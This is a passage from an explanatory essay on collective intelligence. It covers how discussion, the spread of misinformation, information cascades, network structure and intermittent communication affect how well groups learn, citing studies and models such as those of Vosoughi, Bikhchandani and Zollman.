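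These experiments mostly concern groups that exchange numbers. In his online notebook *Collective Cognition* (2002, still updated), the statistician Cosma Shalizi complains that the best-known popular book on crowds offers essentially one explanation of how they can be wise, the averaging of independent guesses. This explanation makes the successes of science and democracy hard to understand, because both depend on interaction.

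Discussion can make a group's estimate more accurate than the average of its members' first guesses. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, put 500 people into chatrooms in groups of four. The estimates that groups agreed on had a normalised error of 0.72, against 1.18 for the average of the members' first guesses. Groups did better when they broke the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, they could picture a building of 100 storeys at about 3.5 metres each, which gives 350 metres and is 26 metres too high. In a second study with 240 people, groups told to break the problem into parts were more accurate than groups told to combine their guesses.

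This does not contradict the data processing inequality. Averaging can only combine people's first guesses, while discussion also draws on things they know about buildings and storeys that those guesses did not contain.

### Does good information spread better than bad?

A large network would filter out some errors by itself if accurate information spread more easily than false information, but the largest early test suggested that false information spreads more easily. Vosoughi and colleagues followed about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets that each begin with one tweet) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another at least 95 per cent of the time, had judged the stories true, false or mixed.

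True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the largest 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so popularity does not explain the difference. With followers, activity and account age held constant, a false story was still 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts spread true and false stories about equally, so the difference came from people.

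Vosoughi and colleagues think novelty may be part of the reason. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise. Looking for new information is sensible, since a repeated story adds little. But an invented story can more easily be new than a true one, because nothing has to happen first. People who look for independent information may therefore end up with less accurate information.

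Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false stories spread through longer and more branching chains than true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* and found that these differences in shape almost vanished when they compared true and false cascades of the same size. False stories seem to spread in much the same way as true ones but are more infectious, meaning that each person who shares one prompts more others to do so.

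A modest difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. If each person who shares a true story prompts 0.5 others to share it on average, the expected cascade has 2 people, by the same sum as for word-of-mouth news. If the figure is 70 per cent higher for a false story, at 0.85, the expected cascade has 6.7 people, more than three times as many. The main result therefore still holds after the reanalysis, but it has a simpler explanation that needs no special mechanism for carrying falsehoods deep into the network.

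The fact-checkers' choice of stories could also have skewed the results. Vosoughi and colleagues had students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and got nearly identical results. But Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news across seven social media platforms*, point out that the true claims that attract fact-checkers are not typical of true claims, because they tend to be controversial or important. They instead analysed more than 10 million posts linking to news sites, using expert ratings of the sites' quality. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7 per cent more shares and likes than the same user's links to the highest-quality ones. Yet people posted far more links to high-quality sites than to low-quality ones, so high-quality sites got more engagement in total.

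The effect was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so algorithms that favour popular posts cannot be the whole explanation. Other evidence suggests that the advantage of false stories is small or depends on the setting. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers in the Diffusion of Vaccine Misinformation*, a study of a Taiwanese forum, found that true threads got 2.39 reposts on average and misinformation 2.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, studied how often 123 stories came back after first dying down. They found stronger evidence that ambiguous stories return than that false ones do, though their best model explained less than 7 per cent of the variation. This suggests that stories are more likely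 to return when they are hard to check.

AI agents may respond to false news differently from people. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation of a social network of AI agents, factual news got more engagement than false news even without fact-checking. The researchers suggest that the agents pass over claims they have little confidence in, and that their training makes them reluctant to share doubtful material. This may help agents reject falsehoods that conflict with what they already know, but a false claim about something new, such as the result of an experiment run yesterday, would be harder for them to recognise.

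One popular explanation for the success of bad information is that people have too little attention to pick out the good. Qiu and colleagues published a model supporting this idea in 2017, but retracted the paper on 7 January 2019 because of a software bug and a discrepancy in their modelling. Editors at the American broadcaster PBS added a note to a news story about the paper, Akpan (2017), *Study retracted*, saying that one result still holds, namely that overloaded users are more likely to share low-quality information. That claim sounds plausible, but a retracted model is weak support for it.

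Fact-checking can improve what spreads, but a little may be worse than none. According to the theoretical paper *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024), users trust stories without a warning more when they know that fact-checkers are at work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 stories are false and fact-checkers flag 20 of them. The chance that an unflagged story is false drops only from 20 per cent to 18.4, but if that persuades people to share more, the other 180 false stories may spread further. The problem grows if AI makes false stories easier to produce while checking stays slow.

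### Better connections and fewer sources

Reducing friction can lower the quality of what people learn. *Searching For Information and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Perego and Yuksel, 2016), a theoretical paper, models a society where people divide their time between doing their own research and learning from others. In the model, people with many contacts learn from others, and those with few do their own research. Some information is lost when people pass on what they have heard, as in the chain of relays.

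When everyone has more contacts, information travels faster, but some people who used to do their own research begin to rely on others instead. They then pass on only second-hand information, adding noise that spreads through the rest of society. As connections increase, the quality of the information in circulation therefore falls at first, then rises once the faster spread outweighs the noise. Perego and Yuksel calculate that it would sometimes be better for the best-connected people to do the original research, because everyone else can reach them easily, but these people have the least reason to do it.

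Using the same model, Perego and Yuksel find that societies that are very good at gathering and spreading information are also the easiest to manipulate by exposing a small group to biased information. In such a society few people produce information and the rest depend on well-connected members, so misleading a small number of people can shift everyone's opinion. This happens even though the people in the model weigh evidence rationally. The result is theoretical, and how far it applies to real networks depends on whether better connections lead people to give up their own research.

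## How fast a group can learn when members see each other's actions but not their evidence

People who pass on second-hand information tell others what they believe, but often people can only watch what others do. An action shows which option somebody chose, but not how strong their evidence was. A British parent in 1975, for example, could see that the neighbours laid their baby on its front, but not whether they had read a study, copied a friend or guessed.

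### Information cascades

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new variety of wheat, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer first runs a small trial that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The result is a private signal, meaning evidence that only one member of a group sees directly. Farmers can see which variety each earlier farmer planted, but not the trial results. If their evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out what perfectly rational people do in this position.

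1. The first farmer has only one trial to go on and follows it, so everyone else can work out what it showed.
2. Suppose the first farmer plants the new variety. If the second farmer's trial also favours it, the second plants it too. If not, the two trials cancel out and the second tosses a coin.
3. If both have planted the new variety, the third farmer knows that the first trial favoured it and that the second probably did. Together these outweigh a single trial, so the third plants the new variety whatever the third trial showed.
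4. The third farmer's choice therefore gives the fourth no new evidence. The fourth is in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after that.

If the first two farmers plant different varieties, the third farmer can tell that the first two trials disagreed and follows their own trial, so the process starts again.

An information cascade begins in step 3, when people's best choice no longer depends on their private signals. After two farmers, the chance of a cascade on the right variety is 59.5 per cent, the chance of one on the wrong variety is 19.5 per cent, and the chance that none has started is 21 per cent. After ten farmers, the chance that none has started is less than 0.1 per cent. If each trial is right with probability p, the group eventually settles on the right variety with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

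| Chance that one trial is right | Chance that the group settles on the right choice | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.3% | 1% |
| 60% | 63% | 8% |
| 70% | 75% | 18% |
| 80% | 86% | 29% |
| 90% | 94% | 40% |

The last column compares the improvement with what a long line of farmers would gain if everyone could see the earlier trial results. They would then almost always end up right. If each trial is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 results is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that watching choices never achieves even half of the possible improvement. Adding more farmers does not make the group more accurate, because no new evidence reaches it once a cascade has started.

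A cascade is also fragile. Even if a thousand farmers plant the same variety, their agreement reflects less evidence than two trials would provide. If somebody publishes one more trial that favours the other variety, the next farmer whose own trial also favours it will switch.

Better information can make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the first farmer's trials are slightly more reliable than the others'. Everyone from the second farmer on then copies the first, and the group is right about 70 per cent of the time instead of 75. The review notes that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest.

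Overconfidence can help, because it leads people to act on their own evidence. If the second farmer always follows the second trial, and the others know this, the first two choices reveal both trials. This raises the group's chance of ending up right from 75 to 81 per cent.

There is some evidence that real people behave this way. The review cites a study of transplant queues in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. It also describes an experiment in which people could see which songs earlier members of their own group had downloaded. The songs' popularity rankings differed greatly between groups, as they would if a few early choices had steered everyone else. But people also conform for other reasons, such as fear of punishment, so uniform behaviour alone does not prove a cascade.

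### Members who keep gathering evidence

Unlike the farmers, who each choose once with one trial, doctors see new patients every week and can change their prescriptions. Because fresh evidence keeps arriving, nobody stays wrong forever, so what matters is how fast the group learns.

Economists measure the speed of learning by how quickly mistakes become rare. If a person learns alone at rate r, the chance of a wrong choice after t periods is roughly e^(−rt). At a rate of 0.01 a day, that chance falls by about 1 per cent each day. If n people share all their signals, each has n × t signals after t periods, so they learn at rate nr.

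*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models a group whose members see one another's actions but not their signals. One of two answers is correct and never changes. In each period, every member gets a new independent signal, chooses the action that seems best from a limited set, and then sees what everyone else chose. Members reason perfectly and care only about being right in the current period. When the signals follow a normal distribution, a group of any size learns at a rate below 4r, where r is the rate at which one person learns alone. Four people who share their signals will therefore eventually do better than any number who only watch one another. Other kinds of signal change the constant, but the limit still does not depend on the group's size.

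Suppose r is 0.01 a day and a group wants to cut its chance of a mistake to one in 1,000. Since e^(−6.9) is about 0.001, the rate multiplied by the time has to reach 6.9. Ignoring smaller terms that matter less over time, one person needs about 690 days and 100 people who share their signals need about 7. If the 100 people see only each other's actions, their rate is below 4r, so they need more than 173 days, over 25 times as long as those who share. The proof gives a more exact limit for a group of n, which simplifies to 4n/(√n + 1)² times r.

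| Members | Rate if they share signals | Highest possible rate if they see only actions | How many times slower, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4r | 1.8r | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10r | 2.3r | 4.3 |
| 100 | 100r | 3.3r | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10,000r | 3.9r | 2,550 |

The proof concerns how long a wrong consensus can last. Suppose A is the right answer, but misleading early signals have led everyone to choose B.

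1. A member leaves the consensus only if their private evidence for A outweighs the evidence for B that comes from everyone else still choosing it.
2. Each day on which nobody leaves strengthens the case for B, because if A were right, somebody would probably have left by now. The private evidence that a member needs in order to leave therefore keeps rising.
3. A larger group has more members who might leave. But it is also more telling when none of them does, so each member needs stronger evidence before leaving. These two effects almost cancel out.

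If a wrong consensus were extremely unlikely to last, a lasting consensus would be almost conclusive evidence, and nobody would leave it. Wrong ones would then last too, so the chance that a wrong consensus survives cannot shrink too quickly, however large the group. When evidence is normally distributed, a person's evidence, measured in log odds, grows by an average of 4r per period, and this is the limit on how fast the group can learn.

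Harel and colleagues also prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's private evidence will almost certainly point to the right answer, yet each member will still rationally choose the wrong one.

This limit applies to the long run, and a large group can still learn a lot early on. When r is 0.01, a member's signal on any one day is right only about 56 per cent of the time. But nobody has seen anyone else's choice on the first day, so the first votes are independent. The majority would be right about 87 per cent of the time among 100 members, and almost always among 10,000. The limit matters most when the first votes leave doubt about the answer.

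Harel and colleagues studied that case by making each member's signal weaker as the group grew, so that the group's total evidence each day stayed the same. In a very large group, members would then almost certainly keep following the first day's majority for any given number of days, and that majority is right at most 84 per cent of the time. If they shared their signals, they would be right 99.9 per cent of the time after ten days.

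### Any network and any strategy

In most real groups, people see only some of the other members. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, extended the result to every strongly connected network, meaning one where information can travel from any member to any other, perhaps through several people. The result holds even when members are patient and may choose a worse action now to draw out information from others later. The limit on learning speed depends only on the strength of the strongest signal that anyone can receive, not on the network's size or shape. If each signal is right 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 people who watch their neighbours learn no faster than ten who share their signals, so the group loses at least 99 per cent of its evidence.

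The proof first shows that everyone learns at the same speed, because anyone can copy a neighbour's last action and do about as well. If this common speed were very high, people's actions would carry far stronger evidence than any one person's signals, so everyone would ignore their own signals and follow the others. Their actions would then add no new information, so learning could not be that fast.

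Members can learn at different speeds if the network isn't strongly connected. If one person watches everyone and nobody else watches anyone, that person learns faster the larger the group is, while the rest learn as slowly as they would alone. Huang and colleagues prove that every network has some slow learners.

They also calculated what happens in the first ten periods when people stand in a line and see only the person on either side. In every period, the people in the line were less likely to be right than five people who shared their signals, so in this case the limit matters early as well as in the long run. Nobody knows how soon it matters with patient members or more complicated networks.

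Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, showed that even if a planner could give every member a rule to follow, the slowest member could not learn faster than a fixed limit. The limit therefore does not come from selfish or short-sighted choices. If signals are right 75 per cent of the time, one person alone learns at a rate of 0.144 and the limit is 0.549, while four people sharing their signals would learn at 0.576. The limit arises because members must nearly always choose the same action to be right almost always, but they can inform one another only if their actions vary with their private signals.

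A planner with a large enough group can get close to this limit. When everyone sees everyone else, members should follow their own evidence when it clearly favours one answer, and otherwise copy the majority's last choice. A planner can also let some members learn much faster at the expense of others. Suppose half of a group of 100 always act only on their latest signal. Their accuracy never improves, but their choices reveal 50 new signals each period, so the other half can learn at 50r. Without a planner, the gain from watching others may be much smaller. According to Brandl, nobody has found a network in which rational members, each acting in their own interest, all learn faster in the long run than a person alone.

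These limits on learning speed assume that actions are too coarse to reveal how strong a member's evidence is, that members never exchange evidence directly, and that the question stays the same. Dropping any of these changes the results.

### Actions that reveal more

If the farmers could plant any share of their land with the new variety, each farmer's share would show how confident they were and so reveal some of their private evidence. There would usually be no cascade. The review notes that even then, people may copy one another if only an exactly correct choice is rewarded.

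When members act repeatedly, having a second, equally good action for each answer can be enough to remove the limit. For example, if each drug comes in two equally good brands, a doctor can choose the drug based on all the evidence so far and use the choice of brand to show which drug the latest patient's results favoured. Brandl shows that with two such actions for each answer and signals that take only two values, a group can learn as fast as if members saw their neighbours' signals.

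Dasaratha and He (2019) show in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* that evidence can be lost even when actions reveal exactly what people believe. Suppose four farmers each run an independent, equally informative trial. Farmers 2 and 3 both learn what farmer 1 believes, and farmer 4 learns what 2 and 3 believe but not what 1 does. The beliefs of farmers 2 and 3 both include farmer 1's trial, so if farmer 4 simply adds up the evidence, that trial counts twice. Farmer 4 could subtract the duplicate if he knew what farmer 1 believed. Otherwise, the best he can do is give each of the two beliefs a weight of two-thirds, which still gives farmer 1's trial too much weight and gives the trials of farmers 2 and 3 too little. Farmer 4 ends up with as much evidence as 3⅔ independent trials instead of four.

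If a hundred neighbours replace farmers 2 and 3, the loss is much greater. The group has 102 trials, but the last farmer's belief is worth fewer than five trials. The errors in any two neighbours' beliefs have a correlation of 0.5, so the hundred neighbours are worth only about two independent ones. Each neighbour's belief contains two trials, so together they are worth nearly four, and the last farmer's own trial brings the total to nearly five.

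The same thing happens when people learn in successive generations. If each generation has K people who all see every belief in the previous generation, each generation eventually adds only 2 − 1/K signals' worth of evidence, or 1.99 out of 100 signals when K is 100. The figure stays below four even if people can see many earlier generations. Using Facebook friendship networks from 100 US colleges, Dasaratha and He also calculated that rational learners would lose 25 to 74 per cent of the evidence, according to the October 2026 version of the paper.

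When newcomers can see the beliefs of the whole previous generation, also telling each of them just one member's private signal raises the share of evidence that reaches later members from almost zero, for large generations, to almost 100 per cent. The newcomer can subtract that signal from the member's belief to find what the previous generation had in common, then subtract this shared part from everyone else's beliefs to find their private signals.

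### Sharing the evidence itself

If members can see everyone's signals, the group learns at the full rate nr. Seeing only neighbours' signals helps less. Brandl finds that when rational members see their neighbours' signals and actions, the upper limit on learning speed is proportional to the largest number of people whose signals any one member sees. If signals are right 75 per cent of the time and nobody sees more than ten people's signals, including their own, the group can learn at most about 38 times as fast as one person alone, whether it has a thousand members or a million.

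Members could also forward the signals they receive. In a strongly connected network, every signal would then reach everyone, and a constant delay would not affect the long-run rate of learning. But in a group of 10,000, each member would have to take in 10,000 signals every period.

The CEO problem in information theory, introduced by Toby Berger, Zhen Zhang and Harish Viswanathan in 1996, covers the case where the channel cannot carry that much. A chief executive wants to know something that only the company's agents can observe, each imperfectly. As *The CEO Problem with rth Power of Difference and Logarithmic Distortions* (2018) describes it, the agents must report without conferring, and their combined rate of sending information is limited because the chief executive can take in only a limited amount.

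Berger and colleagues proved that at any fixed total communication rate, some error remains no matter how many agents report, though a higher rate reduces it. According to *An Infeasibility Result for the Multiterminal Source-Coding Problem*, they worked out how the error depends on the total rate when both the rate and the number of agents are very large.

Suppose the chief executive can take in 11 bits per question and each agent sends a yes or no that is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority of 11 answers is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Even if the company hires 10,000 agents, the chief executive can still hear only 11 of them. Agents who answer many questions at once can use codes in which more of them report and each sends less than one bit per question, but some error remains.

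The limit depends on the rule against conferring. If all the agents could pool their observations, they could agree on the answer and send it in one bit. Smaller meetings can also work. If 121 agents split into 11 groups of 11 and each group sends the chief executive its majority answer, each group is wrong about 8 per cent of the time, but the majority of the 11 groups is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Nobody has to take in more than 11 answers. This assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that each group reports its answer correctly.

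Conferring takes time, though, and works only if people are willing to share what they know and can put it into words. AI agents can send one another the full evidence behind a decision, so the limits on learning from actions need not apply to them. But each agent can still read only a limited amount.

### Questions that change

Cascades last for ever only if the right answer never changes. Suppose 100 farmers have all planted the same variety, and there is then a 10 per cent chance that a new plant disease makes either variety equally likely to be the better one. The better variety changes only 5 per cent of the time, because even when the disease strikes, it stays the same in half of cases. But the possibility of change makes the 101st farmer follow the result of a new trial, and according to the review, the group ends up switching more than 9 per cent of the time. If there is a small chance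 of change in every period, cascades still form, but each one ends once the evidence behind it is too old.

The theorems about learning speed do not apply when the right answer keeps changing, because the chance of a mistake never falls to zero. For this case, Huang and colleagues suggest measuring how often members are right in the long run, but they leave open how efficiently a group would use its evidence.

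The theorems set a limit on how fast doubt about a single question can disappear. The limit is a multiple of r, the speed at which one member learns alone. Better instruments and faster experiments raise the limit by raising r, but adding members who only watch one another does not. In research, though, where one answer often leads to another question, the first round of their choices may settle a question well enough for work on the next to begin.

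## When slower or sparser communication improves results

In the theorems about learning speed, every member receives a new signal in each period, whatever that member does. But researchers usually get evidence only about options that somebody tries. If everyone gives up on an option, evidence about it stops, so a group that shares early results quickly may abandon a good option permanently.

### Exploring and exploiting

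Exploring means trying options whose value nobody knows yet, and exploiting means using the best option so far. Exploiting brings benefits sooner, but it doesn't reveal anything new.

Robert Goldstone, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, used a guessing game to study how groups balance the two, as Nielsen describes on his blog. Players guessed numbers between 1 and 100, each with a hidden score, and tried to collect as many points as possible over several rounds. In some groups, players saw everyone's guesses and scores. In others, they saw mainly those of their neighbours, sometimes along with those of a few distant players.

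Suppose the scores form two hills. The lower hill peaks at number 20, worth 60 points, and the higher one at number 70, worth 100. The score drops by 3 points with each step away from a peak. Ann is at 20 and Ben is at 50, which scores 40. If Ben sees Ann's score, he copies her, and both are then stuck because every number near 20 scores lower. If Ben hears nothing for two rounds and moves five numbers uphill in each, he reaches 60 and scores 70, and Ann can then improve by copying him. With only one hill, the two rounds of silence would only have delayed Ben.

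In Goldstone's game, fully connected groups did best when the scores followed a simple pattern, but groups with a few distant ties did better on harder patterns. Nielsen points out that these problems were artificial.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a simulation of the same trade-off in 2007. Each solution is a string of zeros and ones, and the researcher sets how many other digits affect each digit's contribution to the solution's score. If the digits are independent, changing them one at a time leads to the best solution. If they interact, a change that improves one string can harm another, and there are many solutions that no single change can improve. In each round, an agent copies a contact's solution if it is better than its own, and otherwise tries a small change.

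In *The network science of collective intelligence*, Centola (2022) summarises research showing that fully connected groups solve simple problems fastest. On complex problems, they quickly agree on an inferior solution and rarely find the best one, while groups whose networks spread information more slowly take somewhat longer but often find it.

### Zollman's two treatments

Agents in the simulation can see exactly how good each solution is, but medical researchers only have trial results, which can mislead. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines four researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Researchers A, B, C and D put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent respectively. Each uses the treatment that seems better to them, so only C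 and D test the new one.

1. Suppose the new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two-thirds.
2. D starts at 66 per cent, or odds of 1.94 to 1. Her own result lowers the odds to 1.29, or 56 per cent, so she would carry on.
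3. C's result lowers them again, to 0.86, or 46 per cent, so D gives up too. The other three are now at 32 per cent or less.
4. All four use the old treatment from then on. It tells them nothing about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong.

The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had not heard about C's result, she would have run another test, which might have corrected the mistake.

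Zollman took the general model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. They had proved that an infinite line of people who each see only their two neighbours will settle on the better option, given mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. If the line also contains a "royal family" whom everyone can see, the group may settle on the worse option, because a run of bad luck among the royals misleads everyone at once.

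Real groups are finite, so Zollman simulated small ones 10,000 times for each of three networks: a ring, in which each researcher saw the results of two neighbours; a ring with one person in the middle whom everyone could see; and a fully connected group, in which everyone saw everyone. At every size, the ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment and the fully connected group the least likely, but the fully connected group was by far the quickest. Among all possible networks of six people, sparser ones were more reliable, and density predicted success better than any other common network measure. However, the chance of success ranged only from about 80 to 90 per cent, while the average time needed ranged from a couple of hundred rounds to well over a thousand.

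Zollman's explanation is that unlucky results reach fewer people in a sparse network. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, that person was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round if the group was fully connected.

Stubbornness can protect a good option in the same way. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman found that scientists with extreme beliefs keep studying several options long enough to avoid dropping a good one too early. But if they also see little of each other's work, they never reach agreement.

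### How narrow is the effect?

In Zollman's simulation, the new treatment cured 50.1 per cent of patients and the old one 50 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reports reruns of the simulation with other values, and calls the ring's advantage over the fully connected group the Zollman effect. In groups of six, with 1,000 patients per researcher in each round, the effect fell to about two percentage points when the new treatment cured 51 per cent, and to practically nothing at 53 per cent.

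A sparse network helps by limiting the spread of misleading results, which become rarer as the better treatment's true success rate rises above 50 per cent. Under the binomial distribution, a trial with 1,000 patients points towards the wrong treatment about 46 per cent of the time if the true rate is 50.1 per cent, about a quarter of the time if it is 51 per cent, and only about 3 per cent of the time if it is 53 per cent.

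The effect also shrinks as groups grow. With Zollman's original rates and 100 researchers, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring always did. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. If a tenth of the researchers in the ring were still using the worse treatment during the extra 1,957 rounds, the loss would be the same as if the whole group had used it for 196 rounds. Since the fully connected group makes a permanent mistake only 0.88 per cent of the time, the ring would need about 22,000 rounds to make up for that loss.

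Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model. It may persist everywhere but be too small to detect in places, and a group that can't detect it has no reason to spend extra time to get it. The effect does reverse in a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, where researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If they do so often enough, a fully connected network does better than a ring.

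Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that larger groups and larger trials are always better remedies than less communication. If researchers can't get more data, they recommend that some keep testing the less promising option. This seems right for Zollman's researchers, none of whom tested a treatment they had stopped believing in. A funder could pay D to run a second trial, and all four could then see every result. Hiding C's result from D also leads D to run that trial, but only by accident, and it wastes evidence.

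### Experiments with people

People in a real group may not copy as readily as simulated agents do. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a desert map for oil over 15 rounds. Players could see what some of the others had found. They designed the map to favour exploration, which should have given slow networks the advantage. But players did better when they could learn from each other than when they worked alone, and well-connected groups did better than poorly connected ones. Mason and Watts attributed the disagreement with earlier simulations to an assumption about behaviour that does not hold for real people.

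Centola describes these results as inconsistent, although Mason and Watts report a clear advantage for well-connected groups. He objects that the players were casual online workers, who may not search as professionals do, and that they could see which solutions were popular in general, which the theory rules out.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical problems. Groups with slow networks consistently found better solutions. According to Centola's review, half of the slow-network groups found the best possible solution, and no fully connected group did. However, participants adopted only solutions that were better than their own, as the agents in the simulations do. The experiment is therefore good evidence about groups that follow this rule, but weaker evidence that groups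 would follow it on their own.

A model in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) may explain much of the conflict. Slow networks do better when people copy the contact with the highest score, and fast networks do better when people copy the most common solution among their contacts. A new idea has to win over several people before others will follow the majority, so copying the majority already makes hasty agreement less likely, and the group does not need a slow network as well. If players in the oil game followed what was popular, as Centola suggests, this model would predict the success of the well-connected groups.

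*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) extends the usual model, in which agents only copy one another, by letting two agents combine their abilities to find a solution that neither could reach alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than agents working separately. Slow networks did better when copying was dominant, and highly connected networks did better when agents mostly collaborated. Most of the case for friction concerns sharing finished answers, which is different from sharing the work of finding them.

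Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, varied the connections within 16-person networks working on a complex problem. In tightly clustered networks, where a person's contacts also know each other, members collected more varied information but came up with less varied theories about what it meant.

### Separate first, then together

Some inventions combine two lines of work that must both exist first. In a 2016 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, described in *Collective minds*, groups of six tried to discover chemical compounds at three levels of difficulty in a virtual laboratory. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs and exchanged members twice. The groups that split up got further.

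Suppose a discovery needs results from two lines of work, and each of three separate pairs is equally likely to take up either. The pairs will cover both lines three times out of four. If all six people join whichever line succeeds first, nobody works on the other, and the two results can never be combined. The pairs must still exchange members, because a pair with only one of the results can't make the discovery alone.

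Changing the timing of contact can have the same effect as changing who is in contact. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Small changes to a route often lead to a dead end, because changing one leg means changing others. Each person had 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds. They saw the other two members' latest routes after every attempt in some trials, after every third attempt in others, and never in the rest. In a second version, people could also reload their own best route with one click.

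| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which someone found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried by the group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Attempts that came close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of these close attempts that the person then improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Trials in which someone found the shortest route, with reloading | 39.1% | 39.3% | 38.1% |

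In an analysis that adjusted for differences between maps and people, groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact. The difference between their success rate and that of groups with no contact could be due to chance. But the average route was much better with intermittent contact than with no contact, and as good as with constant contact.

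The two middle rows for attempts help explain this. People in constant contact often came close to the best route because they copied good ones, but they rarely improved on the routes they copied. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of all attempts that were close and led to an improvement, which is 0.5 per cent with constant contact, 0.9 with intermittent contact and 0.6 with none. After a period apart, the person with the best route also gained from seeing others' worse routes, which can contain good stretches that the leader has missed.

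Letting people reload their own best route with a click removed most of the advantage of intermittent contact. They explored less, much as people did when they could always see others' routes. So a person can settle on a route too early even without a group's influence.

Groups of three strangers spent under fifteen minutes on each map, and a score showed them immediately how good a route was. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect the result to hold for simple problems, or for problems so irregular that copying part of someone else's answer is useless.

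Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes Bret Beheim's 2025 analysis of 400 years of Go games. The variety of opening moves grew as the game spread to separate communities, then collapsed with globalisation, online play and AI programs stronger than any human. The loss of variety doesn't necessarily mean that play got worse, because players may have abandoned some openings after learning that they were bad.

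Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that all these arrangements work by preserving different solutions for a while, which delays agreement. They point out that a group can also slow down by making its members less likely to copy one another. The principle of maintaining diversity has a limit, because in a model by Pöyhönen (2017), diversity among scientists helps only when problems are hard enough.

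### Practices that need several contacts

Friction can also help when people already know the right answer and the aim is to spread it. One conversation is enough to pass on a piece of news, but few people take up a demanding new practice, such as a diet or an unfamiliar way of working, until several of their contacts have done so. Sociologists call the spread of news a simple contagion and the spread of such practices a complex contagion. According to Centola, news usually spreads best through networks with short paths, while complex knowledge and new behaviour spread best through clustered networks with longer paths.

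Suppose 100 people stand in a ring and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Two neighbours start something.

- If one contact is enough to pass it on, four new people join at each step, and it reaches everyone in 25 steps. A single extra tie between one of the two starters and a person on the opposite side cuts this to 13.
- If people need two contacts, only two join at each step, and it takes 49 steps. The extra tie saves just one of them, because the person at its far end has only one contact who has joined.
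- If two neighbours on the opposite side each know both starters, the practice crosses at once, and the time falls to 25 steps. Researchers call a connection like this a wide bridge.

In a 2010 online experiment, Centola found that a health-related behaviour spread further and faster through clustered networks than through random ones with the same number of ties. This seemed to contradict the usual view that long-distance ties are the most useful.

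Later work by Dean Eckles, Elchanan Mossel and colleagues partly restored the usual view by showing that long ties speed up even complex contagion if people occasionally act on a single contact. Suppose the person at the far end of the extra tie has a 5 per cent chance at each step of joining after seeing just one contact join. That person joins after 20 steps on average, and the first of their neighbours follows about five steps later, which starts a second wave. In a ring of 100, the original waves are already halfway round by then. In a ring of 10,000, they would need 4,999 steps to finish, so a 25-step wait makes little difference. Clustering therefore matters most in small networks and for practices that nobody adopts after seeing only one contact do so.

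### Friction added on purpose

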